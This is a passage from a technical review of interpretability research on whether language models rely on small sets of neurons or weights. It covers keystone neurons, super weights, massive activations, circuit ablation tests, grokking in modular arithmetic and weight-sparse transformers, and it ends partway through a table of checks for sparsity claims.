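The gain on the 8B model is eight problems out of 500, which could be noise. It looks large only in comparison with full fine-tuning, which made that model much worse. The 1B gains are larger, and in a separate experiment on detecting unsafe prompts, training only keystone neurons raised the 8B model's accuracy from 71.5% to 82.8%, while full training raised it to 75.7%. But the study reports no run that trained the same number of randomly chosen neurons, so the benefit may come from changing few weights, regardless of which ones.

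Subramanian and colleagues included a random control, and it outperformed the supposed super weights. They trained between 100 and 8,192 weights of OLMo-1B on the science questions and froze the rest. Accuracy was 60.7% before training. It fell to about 25% with every set of supposed super weights but rose to 64.2% with 4,096 random weights from the same type of matrix. It reached 68.8% with LoRA, a standard method that adjusts every weight in a matrix in a coordinated way. They ran each of these two controls once.

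The failure may have less to do with super weights than the paper's title suggests. Only nine weights caused the largest spikes on every text the researchers tried, so a set of 100 or more must consist mostly of weights that are large but not super weights. The researchers also used only one learning rate, and the trained weights changed by 8% on average and by up to 31%. A lower rate might have avoided the collapse.

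The two studies don't directly contradict each other. Ji and colleagues trained whole rows and columns at a fifth of the learning rate. They report that keystone weights moved by an average of only 0.00000005. This is puzzling because their optimiser typically moves a weight by about 0.00002 in a single step, and it took about 600 steps. Either most of the weights hardly moved or the average includes frozen ones. In any case, the damage from removing a unit is weak evidence of whether training should target it.

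### A unit everything depends on

A model can depend completely on a unit that does none of the task's computation. Suppose a network's output is

$$y = c\,f(x),$$

where one unit supplies the constant $c = 1$ and the rest of the network computes $f$. Removing that unit makes the output zero on every input, so it is as important as any unit could be. But it has no role in working out $f(x)$, which might take ten other units or ten million. Holding $c$ at its mean reveals this, because the output stays the same.

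Massive activations fit this description closely. The evidence for keystone neurons is mixed. Mean replacement failed, but the breadth of the damage suggests a general support role. Disabling a unit that did the computation for mathematics should hurt mathematics more than translation or factual recall.

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) found a more selective effect. They trained a small network to predict, from one layer of a Qwen2.5-7B model, whether the model would answer correctly, and then zeroed the 1% of positions in that layer on which the prediction relied most. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 75.2% to 37.0%, while one test of factual recall rose by 3.6 points and another fell by 3.0. Zeroing massive activations or super weights in the same layer changed MATH500 accuracy by less than a point. The difference between mathematics and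 factual recall could also be due to response length, because mathematics problems require long responses and factual questions need only short ones. Xu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and note that some of the selected positions may simply have large activations.

These results don't show that a small part of the model is enough on its own, because none of the studies tested the critical units with the others removed. The random removals in the keystone study suggest that it isn't. Removing about 14,000 random neurons, or 1.1% of those in the Llama model, cut MATH500 accuracy from 49.6% to 13.0%, although a random sample of that size would include only about one of the 90 keystone neurons on average. The model's mathematical ability therefore depends on many neurons outside the keystone set.

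A model can also perform well without a single point of failure. OLMo-2-7B has no massive activations, and Sun and colleagues found that GPT-2 did not develop them when its attention heads had explicit, learnable constants. In models that do have them, the constant may be stronger than necessary. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced the massive activations in Qwen3-4B to a single layer, where a normalisation step and the MLP block together amplify the first token. Masking some of the amplified values before they reached the attention heads raised a fine-tuned version's scores on five benchmarks by less than a point each.

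Massive activations also make a model harder to compress. Engineers often save memory by rounding numbers to a few hundred evenly spaced levels, and the largest and smallest values determine the spacing. In LLaMA2-7B, the massive activations run from about −1,500 to 2,600. With 8-bit rounding, the levels would be at least 16 apart, so a typical activation of 0.2 would round to the same level as zero. Yu and colleagues avoid this by storing the outlier separately at full precision.

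## Small neuron groups that change a language model's answer

Removing keystone neurons or a super weight damages a language model on nearly every task, but removing other small groups of neurons can change its answer to a particular question. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which the interpretability company Goodfire published in October 2026, gives an example. The language model Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the villain. When Goodfire removed 18 of its neurons, it answered "Simba", the hero, and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91.

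The riddle takes two steps, first to Simba and then to Scar, so the model seemed to stop after the first. Goodfire found the 18 neurons with an attribution graph, which traces an answer back through the units that contributed to it. The random neurons from the same layers are a matched control, and the group passed that test easily. But the test doesn't show how many of the 18 were needed for the change, whether other neurons would have worked as well, or whether the 18 carry any information about the film. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz) investigates these questions for similar groups in smaller models.

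### The case for studying neurons

A list of 18 neurons helps explain an answer only if someone can describe what the neurons do. Many researchers had given up on interpreting single neurons, because they often respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network representing more concepts than it has neurons must use each neuron for several concepts. Researchers therefore often train a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the activations into features that are easier to interpret.

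Cammarata argues that this indirect approach is mostly unnecessary. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. These figures depend on what counts as one function. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which Cammarata regards as a natural extension of its function.

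In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the model's shared channel, as well as what activates them. They describe a neuron that promotes the word "John" both in text about who wrote one of the Gospels and in unrelated text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

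Finding neurons with clear roles does not show that a model needs only a few neurons. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many MLP blocks. On each token they zeroed the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen blocks, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons each of 23 models had to keep for its loss to rise by at most 2.9%. The table shows the results for the four families without routers.

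| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest and needed about twenty times as many on each token, though this was a smaller share of its total (21.5% compared with 37.9%). Part of the increase may come from the limit of 2.9% of each model's loss, which is a smaller absolute amount for a larger model because its loss is lower. The neurons that matter also change from token to token, so even a small number per token would not give a small set that is sufficient for a whole task.

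*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among shared neurons, which respond alike in independently trained models. Their number grows roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7, so doubling the total adds only 41–62% more shared neurons, and they make up a smaller fraction of the network. The shared neurons become more selective in larger models, while the rest stay less selective. This need not contradict Cammarata's 90%, though it seems to, because selectivity describes what activates a neuron, and the "John" neuron would also look mixed by that standard.

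### Twelve neurons that passed the usual tests

Yavuz studied groups of 12 neurons because a group that small has few enough subsets ($2^{12} = 4{,}096$) to test them all. Each group combined the six neurons with the largest measured effects and the next six by a gradient-based estimate, so that neurons with weak individual effects could also be selected.

The first experiment used Qwen3-0.6B and ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, A and B. Yavuz measured the margin (the logit of the correct letter minus that of the other letter) and intervened only at the last token of the prompt.

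| Intervention | Fall in the margin |
|---|---|
| 12 selected neurons set to zero | 27% |
| 12 random neurons from the same layers set to zero | 0% |
| The selected neurons set to zero on ten new questions | 24% |
| The selected neurons given their values from another question with the same correct letter | 0% |
| The selected neurons given their values from a question with the other correct letter | −1% |

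The neurons' values from a question about a different capital worked just as well as the right ones, so the neurons apparently carried no information about the particular question. On their own, the first three rows look like good evidence that the group helps the model recall capitals. The effects were also additive, with the sum of the single-neuron effects predicting the effect of each subset almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.99$). They transferred to rephrased questions, where the subsets' effects had rank correlations of 0.96 to 1.00 with the original ones.

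The neurons' activations were nearly constant, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical difference of only 0.12 from their average on the other questions. Swapping therefore changes an activation by about 5% as much as zeroing does. If the effect on the margin is proportional to the change in activation, a swap should change the margin by about 1%, close to what Yavuz measured.

The constant probably did not favour either letter, since that would help on questions where the letter was right and hurt on the others. The same neuron had the strongest effect on all ten questions, even when Yavuz swapped the order of the options. A simple model that fits these results divides the constant in the earlier formula $y = c\,f(x)$ among several neurons:

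$$m(q) = \Big(b + \sum_{i=1}^{12} c_i\Big)\, f(q),$$

where $f(q)$ is the evidence for the right answer to question $q$, which other parts of the network work out. The constants $c_i$ from the 12 neurons and $b$ from elsewhere only amplify it.

Under this model, the group would pass all three of the usual tests because its signal is constant. Most random neurons lack a constant signal, so zeroing them does little. The constant signals add up, so the effects of zeroing them are additive. They are also the same for every question, so zeroing them lowers every margin by the same percentage, which looks like transfer.

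Yavuz's swap is a content-matched replacement, which is resample ablation using another input of the same form, so only the specific content changes. A null result therefore applies only to what differs between the inputs. The 12 neurons might still carry something all the questions share, such as their multiple-choice format.

### From Scar to Simba in smaller models

For the second experiment, Yavuz wrote 20 two-step questions, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" The answer to the first step, France, is called the bridge. Three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters answered nearly all the single steps correctly, but only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions. Yavuz kept the combined questions for which a model got both single steps right and preferred the correct final answer to the bridge by a margin of at least 1.

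Yavuz copied in activations from the first step rather than removing neurons. For the *Lion King* question, the model first answered who the film's main character is. Yavuz recorded the activations of 12 neurons at the last token and inserted them while the model answered the full question. The answer counts as flipped if the bridge's first token then has a higher logit than the right answer's first token.

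| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by the 12 selected neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Written answer began with the bridge | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest subset that flipped the *Lion King* answer | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Smallest subset for each flipped question (range) | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |

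The full group was rarely needed to change the answer. The smallest subset that did so had a median size of four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B and two in each of the other models.

Unlike the neurons in the capitals task, these neurons depended on the question. On their own question, the margin fell by 152–189%, and a fall of more than 100% flips the answer. When Yavuz used the same neurons on a different two-step question, with activations from that question's own first step, the margin typically fell by only 9–18%. If the neurons had carried a constant signal, the effect would have transferred to other questions.

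Part of the effect was general disruption, since activations from an unrelated two-step question also lowered the margin, typically by 85–92%. Activations from the matching first step lowered it about twice as much. They also raised the bridge's logit by a median of 4.1, so they did more than suppress the right answer.

### Minimal and disjoint sets

A flipping set is *minimal* if no smaller set within it also flips the answer. Two sets are *disjoint* if they share no neurons. Suppose replacing neurons A, B and C lowers the margin by 5, 3 and 2 respectively, and these effects add up. The answer flips when the total exceeds the starting margin.

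| Neurons replaced | Fall in margin | Starting margin of 4 | Starting margin of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | flips (minimal) | no flip |
| B | 3 | no flip | no flip |
| C | 2 | no flip | no flip |
| A and B | 8 | flips | flips (minimal) |
| A and C | 7 | flips | flips (minimal) |
| B and C | 5 | flips (minimal) | no flip |
| A, B and C | 10 | flips | flips |

With a margin of 4, {A} and {B, C} are disjoint minimal sets. With a margin of 6, both minimal sets contain A, so A looks indispensable, even though only the model's confidence has changed.

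Yavuz found disjoint flipping sets for 3 of the 10 flipped questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. They were more common when the model was less confident, as in the example. Yavuz found them for 13 of the 15 flipped questions with a starting margin below 4, and for 4 of the other 13. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the data, and identified the disjoint sets from the logits without checking what the model would write.

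If the neurons' effects add, two disjoint sets can each flip an answer only when the whole group lowers the margin by more than twice its starting value. The typical drop was slightly smaller, so addition alone can't explain all the disjoint sets. Subsets typically had about 20% less effect than the sum of their neurons' individual effects, which suggests that the neurons' roles partly overlap. Large interactions between pairs were rare, at 22 of 2,112 pairs across the three models.

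Yavuz calls each of the disjoint sets sufficient because replacing either one is enough to change the answer. In the terms used earlier, they are closer to necessary sets, since disturbing either one destroys the right answer. Yavuz did not test them with the rest of the model removed, as the earlier definition of sufficient requires. Finding two such sets therefore suggests that the model can fail in either of two places, not that it has a backup if one set is disturbed.

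### Applying these tests to the 18 neurons

Yavuz did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons, because Qwen3-32B was too large for the available memory, and does not claim to refute Goodfire's demonstration. The demonstration still shows that removing these neurons causes the model's answer to this riddle to change, and that the number and layers of the removed neurons do not explain the change. It does not show that all 18 neurons matter, or that they would be enough without the rest of the model.

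The switch to "Simba" is weaker evidence that the neurons perform the second step of the riddle. Yavuz's models often gave the bridge when they failed a two-step question without any intervention, so a weakened model may fall back on it. In Qwen3-1.7B, zeroing 12 neurons chosen for their effect on the *Lion King* question produced "Simba". But zeroing a group chosen for a question about the birthplace of the *Mona Lisa*'s painter changed the answer from "Italy" to "France" rather than to the bridge, Leonardo.

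Goodfire could test whether the 18 neurons are specific to this riddle by giving them their values from a riddle about another film. If the model still answered "Scar", the group would probably be supplying a general signal. If the answer changed, the neurons would be more closely tied to this riddle, though disruption could again explain some of the change. Testing all 262,144 subsets would take 64 times as many runs as for a group of 12, but a random sample of subsets of each size could show roughly how many neurons the effect requires.

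### Several circuits for one task

Whether several small parts of a network can each produce the right answer is a separate question from how many can spoil it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied it in networks small enough to search completely. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran its possible circuits separately and scored each one by

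$$\text{circuit error} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of inputs on which circuit and network agree}}{\text{number of inputs}} .$$

Méloux and colleagues found many different circuits with zero error. For a given circuit, they also found several valid interpretations, in which different combinations of logic gates matched the same neurons' activations. XOR has only four possible inputs, so perfect agreement is much easier to reach than it would be for language. The researchers also question whether an explanation has to be unique, since one that lets people predict or control the network may be good enough in practice.

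In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found multiple circuits in GPT-2 for the name-completion task that Wang and colleagues had studied. Each circuit was a set of edges, the connections that carry one component's output to a later component. They trained a mask to keep as few edges as possible while preserving performance, then searched again with a penalty for reusing edges from the first circuit. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit ranked the right name above the wrong one every time. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each about 4% of the total. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of their union, whereas random sets of the same sizes would share about 46.

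These two circuits are not simply spare copies of each other. When Chen and colleagues kept only the edges outside the first circuit, accuracy was 46%, about chance, even though those edges included 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289. Either the shared edges were necessary in that setting or the rest of the network interfered with the second circuit. Chen and colleagues also found a working circuit with only three edges, and could still find good circuits after excluding any one of the three. They conclude that the task has no essential core.

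In their view, multiple circuits are a feature of the model's normal operation, unlike backup heads, which respond to an ablation. But their sufficiency test sets about 96% of the edges to zero, a state the model never enters in normal use. The test therefore shows that several small circuits can do the task, but not that the intact model uses them all. The search also chose from about 32,500 edges, and some circuits might work because the search was so flexible. Running it on an untrained network would help test this, since Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

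## Modular addition and transformers trained with few weights

The best evidence linking sparsity to an efficient solution comes from small transformers that learn modular addition. Researchers have worked out the algorithm these networks use, so they can check a sparse ranking against it.

The task is addition modulo 113, which keeps only the remainder after division by 113. For example, 50 + 80 is 130, which leaves 17. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. Training accuracy quickly reached 100% while test accuracy stayed low, so the network had apparently memorised its examples. After about 10,000 passes through the data, test accuracy rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump known as grokking.

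### Adding with angles

The trained network represents each number as an angle. At frequency $k$, the number $a$ has the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, so 113 steps bring the angle back to where it started. The calculation has three steps:

1. The embedding, which turns each input token into a list of numbers, supplies the sines and cosines of the two angles, $A = w_k a$ and $B = w_k b$.
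2. The attention and MLP layers combine them into the sine and cosine of the summed angle:
$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A\,\cos B - \sin A\,\sin B,$$
$$\sin(A+B) = \sin A\,\cos B + \cos A\,\sin B.$$
3. The output weights use a similar identity to compute $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ for every candidate answer $c$, and add the results over several frequencies to give the logit of $c$.

The cosine in the last step is 1 when $c$ is the right answer. Nanda and colleagues' main network used five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

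Take 50 + 80 at frequency 14. After dropping full turns, the angles are 70.1° and 328.1°. Their cosines are 0.341 and 0.849, and their sines are 0.940 and −0.528. The identity for the cosine gives

$$0.341 \times 0.849 - 0.940 \times (-0.528) = 0.79,$$

and the identity for the sine gives 0.62. These are the cosine and sine of 38.2°, which is the angle for 17. The network therefore arrives at the remainder without dividing anything.

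One frequency is not enough. The table shows the scores of four candidate answers, assuming that all five frequencies have equal weight.

| Candidate answer | Score from frequency 14 | Score from all five |
|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.712 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 0.998 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.994 | 2.59 |

At frequency 14, adding 8 to a number turns its angle by almost exactly a full circle, so 25 scores nearly as high as the correct answer, 17. The other four frequencies separate the two. With all five frequencies, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 33 and 1, and both score well below the correct answer.

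### Removing and keeping frequencies

To test this account, Nanda and colleagues split the network's output into its frequencies and set some of them to zero. Removing any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss significantly, while removing any of the other 51, which served as controls, did no harm. They also found ten directions in the MLP activations, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency, and removed either those directions or everything else.

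| Intervention | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the output | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP activations | 0.00000012 |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

Without the ten directions, the network did worse than chance, since guessing evenly among 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73. The small improvements in the middle rows matter less, because the loss was already close to zero. The directions are necessary and sufficient, and the researchers know what each one contributes to the answer.

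Although the algorithm uses only five frequencies, a ranking of the network's neurons by importance could be fairly even. Of the 512 MLP neurons, 433 each mostly followed one of the five key frequencies, an average of about 87 neurons per frequency. Removing one neuron would therefore leave dozens of others working at the same frequency.

Not every network that learns modular addition uses few frequencies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that one-layer transformers use three to eight, whereas earlier work found that one-layer networks without attention use about half as many frequencies as the modulus, which would be all 56 for a modulus of 113.

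Sparsity also depends on how the researcher divides the network into parts. Networks that learn modular multiplication appear to use all the ordinary frequencies, which had suggested a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the same networks look sparse after a change of coordinates. When the modulus is prime, every number except zero is a power of one fixed number, so multiplying numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is $3^2$ and 4 is $3^4$, so their product is $3^6$, which leaves a remainder of 1. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, a few frequencies stand out.

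For most tasks, no one knows the right coordinates in advance. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, try to learn them by splitting each weight matrix into a sum of simple matrices. They define a component's causal importance on an input as the extent to which ablating it would change the output. They then train the components to reproduce the network while keeping as few as possible important on each input. The method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models. Because the training objective rewards sparse importance, a sparse result on a larger network would need separate confirmation.

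### Output per unit of weight

Why would training replace a memorised solution that already gets every training example right? Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that the general solution is more efficient, meaning that it produces larger logits for the same parameter norm. Their networks minimise

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

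where $\theta$ is the list of all the weights. The second term is weight decay, a penalty on the squared L2 norm. Once every training answer is right, larger logits still lower $L$ because they make the answers more confident, but they usually require larger weights.

Suppose a memorising circuit needs a norm of 10 to give the right answers a certain logit, while a general circuit needs a norm of 5. The penalties are then $50\alpha$ and $12.5\alpha$. Training can keep the same logit with a quarter of the penalty by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the memorising one. The jump in test accuracy comes late because the general circuit takes longer to learn. In a simple simulation of two competing circuits, Varma and colleagues saw grokking only when the general circuit was both more efficient and slower to learn.

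The theory also predicts that memorising becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, because a memorising circuit has to store each example, while a general circuit handles new examples without any change. At some critical dataset size, the two circuits should be equally efficient.

Varma and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113. They isolated memorisation by training networks on random labels, and the general solution by selecting networks whose logits came almost entirely from the sines and cosines. To produce a logit of a given size, the memorising networks needed a larger norm when they had more examples to store, while the norm of the general networks did not depend on the number of examples. Individual networks varied a lot, and a few memorising networks were more efficient than general ones.

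They also took networks that had learned the task perfectly and continued training them on only some of the sums. The theory predicts that below the critical dataset size, training will replace the general solution with a memorised one. Test accuracy did collapse below a certain size, which they call ungrokking. As predicted, the final accuracy was the same for different strengths of weight decay. Near the critical size, the two solutions might also coexist. In at least 6 of 200 training runs, test accuracy rose late and only partially, reaching 83% in one example.

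These results are strong evidence for the theory because Varma and colleagues predicted the behaviours before observing them. Ungrokking also shows that efficiency in this sense depends on the training data, because the general algorithm is the more efficient solution for a thousand or more sums but not for a handful.

The main difficulty, which Varma and colleagues acknowledge, is that grokking sometimes happens without weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent may itself favour efficient circuits. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that learned modular arithmetic without weight decay while their norm rose continuously, and correctly concludes that grokking does not require a falling norm. But a rising norm does not show that the general solution was inefficient, because without weight decay, training can keep enlarging the logits and the weights together. Measuring the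 ratio of logit size to weight norm in those networks would be a better test.

### Few neurons or small weights

A network can have a low parameter norm and still use many neurons. Suppose a neuron outputs its weighted sum when positive and zero otherwise, and has one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 2. For a positive input $x$, it contributes $4x$, and its squared weights add up to 8. Two such neurons whose weights are all $\sqrt{2}$ contribute $2x$ each, so their total is also $4x$, and their four squared weights also add up to 8. Weight decay therefore penalizes both arrangements equally, which may partly explain why the addition network spreads each frequency over dozens of neurons.

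In some tasks, the general solution does use few neurons. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, trained networks with 1,000 hidden neurons on sparse parity. Every input is a list of 40 values, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of the values at three fixed positions. The networks had to learn these positions from 1,000 examples.

Merrill and colleagues ranked the neurons by the size of their incoming weights and looked for the smallest top group that reproduced all the full network's predictions. Before grokking, this group was a large part of the network. Afterwards, it had 6 neurons in three of the five runs and 8 in the other two. Until shortly before grokking, these 6 or 8 neurons had about the same average norm as a random group of the same size. Their norm then grew rapidly while that of the other neurons declined, and the other neurons became worse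 at reproducing the predictions on their own. Merrill and colleagues describe this as competition between a dense subnetwork that generalises poorly and a sparse one that generalises well.

Here a sparse ranking of neurons did identify a small sufficient set, and the network really had learned a compact solution. It was not the smallest one, though. If $X$ is the sum of the three relevant inputs and $\sigma(z)$ is $z$ when positive and 0 otherwise, then

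$$1 + 2\,\sigma(X-1) - \sigma(X+1) - \sigma(-X-1)$$

gives the right answer in every case. With two inputs of 1 and one of −1, for example, $X = 1$ and the formula gives $1 + 0 - 2 - 0 = -1$. A network needs only four neurons to compute this, one of which just supplies the constant 1, but none of the five training runs found it.

### The Gini coefficient and its baselines

In the addition network, the sparse ranking of frequencies appeared after the algorithm did. Nanda and colleagues found that the general algorithm formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while test accuracy was still poor. Over the next 4,600 passes, weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution. The Gini coefficient of the frequencies in the embedding and output weights rose sharply only during this period. The coefficient therefore mainly tracked the removal of the memorised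 solution, and a researcher relying on it would have missed most of the general algorithm's development.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking*, compared this kind of coefficient with several baselines. They trained 48-layer transformers on arithmetic modulo 97 and measured how the power in the embedding weights was distributed over frequencies. The Gini coefficient rose sharply around the time the networks began to generalise. Stronger weight decay led to higher values, but the coefficient rose even without it, so weight decay alone doesn't explain the rise.

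The most useful baseline was a shuffled copy of the trained weights, which keeps every value but moves it to a random position. Shuffling lowered the coefficient to the level of random weights, so the trained network's high coefficient depended on how the weights were arranged, not only on their sizes. The trained network also scored more than three times as high as one with fixed random frequency features.

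However, the reported values do not fit the paper's own formula, so the direction of the shuffling result is more trustworthy than its size. Zhang and colleagues report a coefficient near zero for random weights, but the frequency powers of such weights follow an exponential distribution, which has a Gini coefficient of 0.5. Using amplitudes instead of powers would still give about 0.29. A value of 0.55 is well above a baseline of zero but barely distinguishable from noise when the baseline is 0.5.

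In the same study, Zhang and colleagues estimated description length more directly. They rounded the weights to four levels, cut the matrices into small blocks and estimated the length of the shortest program that could generate each block. This estimate fell sharply when the networks generalised but stayed high when the training labels were random. Shuffling the trained weights raised it almost to its starting level. The general solution therefore seems to have a shorter description as well as a sparser spectrum.

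The same networks had many more layers than the task required. Skipping the attention heads in layers 16 to 31 had almost no effect on accuracy, and a transformer with only two layers showed the same late jump in test accuracy. The importance scores were sparse across layers largely because the researchers had deliberately included the extra layers.

### Training with most weights at zero

Another way to make a network sparse is to enforce sparsity throughout training instead of pruning afterwards. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with small language models trained on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept, usually over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000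 was non-zero.

They then looked for circuits for 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. One task is to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. They could remove individual neurons, channels inside attention heads, and connections to the shared channel, all of which they call nodes. For each task, they trained a mask to keep as few nodes as possible at a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right token. They set every other node to its mean over the training data.

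Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with equal loss on ordinary code. Gao and colleagues mainly measure circuit size by the number of edges, which are non-zero weights between nodes. This measure favours sparse models, because ten neurons that read from ten channels have 100 edges in a dense model but may have only a few in a sparse one. Counting nodes as well would show how much of the difference comes from needing fewer nodes rather than having fewer connections between them.

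The circuits passed both kinds of removal test. The model still did the task when everything outside the circuit was fixed at its mean value, and removing only the circuit severely damaged performance. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges, which is small enough to describe in full. One neuron in the first MLP block detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the output.

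A circuit for lists provided a further test. Python code can place one list inside another, and the model has to predict whether one or two closing brackets come next. The circuit detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the preceding text. If that description is right, a very long list should dilute the average and cause the model to predict one bracket when two are needed. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Successfully predicting a new error is stronger evidence than ablation that the researchers understand the circuit.

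Later work extends the analysis to single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers have an interpretable role, far more than in dense models.

The models use few non-zero weights because training forced them to, and they are less efficient in other ways. In a model of fixed size, making more of the weights zero worsened its predictions. Enlarging the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improved both its predictions and its circuits, but each non-zero weight then takes more bits to locate. The main disadvantage of the sparse models is that they needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues expect that such models will never match the efficiency of dense ones.

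Researchers do not yet know whether dense models contain similar circuits. In a preliminary experiment, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with maps that translate its activations into those of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and applied the translated change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. This suggests that the two models represent the mark in related ways, but it is not evidence that the dense model's circuit is equally small.

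### Few active neurons

A model can also have dense weights but limit how many neurons are active at once. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) released five-layer models trained on short children's stories. Their main model has 8,192 MLP neurons per layer, but only the eight most active in each layer can pass on a signal at each token.

For each of 16 prompts, the researchers searched for a small group of neurons that kept at least 95% of the predicted word's probability with all other MLP neurons set to zero. They found a group of at most 50 neurons for 15 of the prompts, and the median size was 12. They then removed each group from the intact model. The results for six prompts show that the two tests can give very different results.

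| Predicted word | Neurons in the group | Probability kept by the group alone | Probability left without the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| mirror | 3 | 96% | 90% |
| read | 10 | 96% | 60% |
| eat | 11 | 96% | 20% |
| better | 10 | 97% | 4% |
| cry | 15 | 99% | 1% |
| table | 19 | 96% | 1% |

The percentages are shares of the word's original probability. Three neurons were enough to predict "mirror", though they were barely necessary, so other neurons must be able to support the same word. By contrast, removing four neurons cut the probability of "table" by at least 80%, but 19 were needed to sustain the prediction on their own.

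Zero is a more natural replacement value here than in most networks, because nearly every neuron is at zero on any given token. The random control, however, is very weak. Korznikov and colleagues report that removing 11 random neurons left the probability of "eat" almost unchanged. That prompt has ten words, so at about one token per word, at most 400 of the model's 40,960 neurons are active on it. A random group of 11 would contain an active neuron only about one time in ten. A fairer control would use neurons that are active on the prompt. Each group was also selected and tested on a single prompt, so it may not work for other sentences that end in the same word.

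Although the groups were small, the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as a dense model that reached about the same loss with 1,024. Korznikov and colleagues also trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers, which it did fairly closely. Each dense neuron blended the roles of roughly 150 sparse ones, which let the layer do a similar job with fewer neurons but made each neuron harder to interpret.

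## The checks a sparsity claim has to pass

The checks on a sparse ranking work best in order, from the code that produces it to the claim about efficiency, because an early mistake invalidates every later check. For example, if a program zeroes part of every head instead of one head, a thousand random controls will repeat the mistake.

| | Check | Error it catches | What a pass does not prove |
|---|---|---|---|
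| 1 | Confirm that the code changes only the chosen unit | Programming mistakes | That the replacement value is sensible |
| 2 | Use a measure with room to move, such as a difference in logits | A loss so near zero that only the largest effects register | That the measure captures the behaviour of interest |
| 3 | Repeat the measurement at higher numerical precision | Effects that rounding creates or hides | That the effect is large enough to matter |
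| 4 | Compare the concentration with that of noise and of an untrained network | Unevenness that almost any scores would have | That the top units are the right ones |
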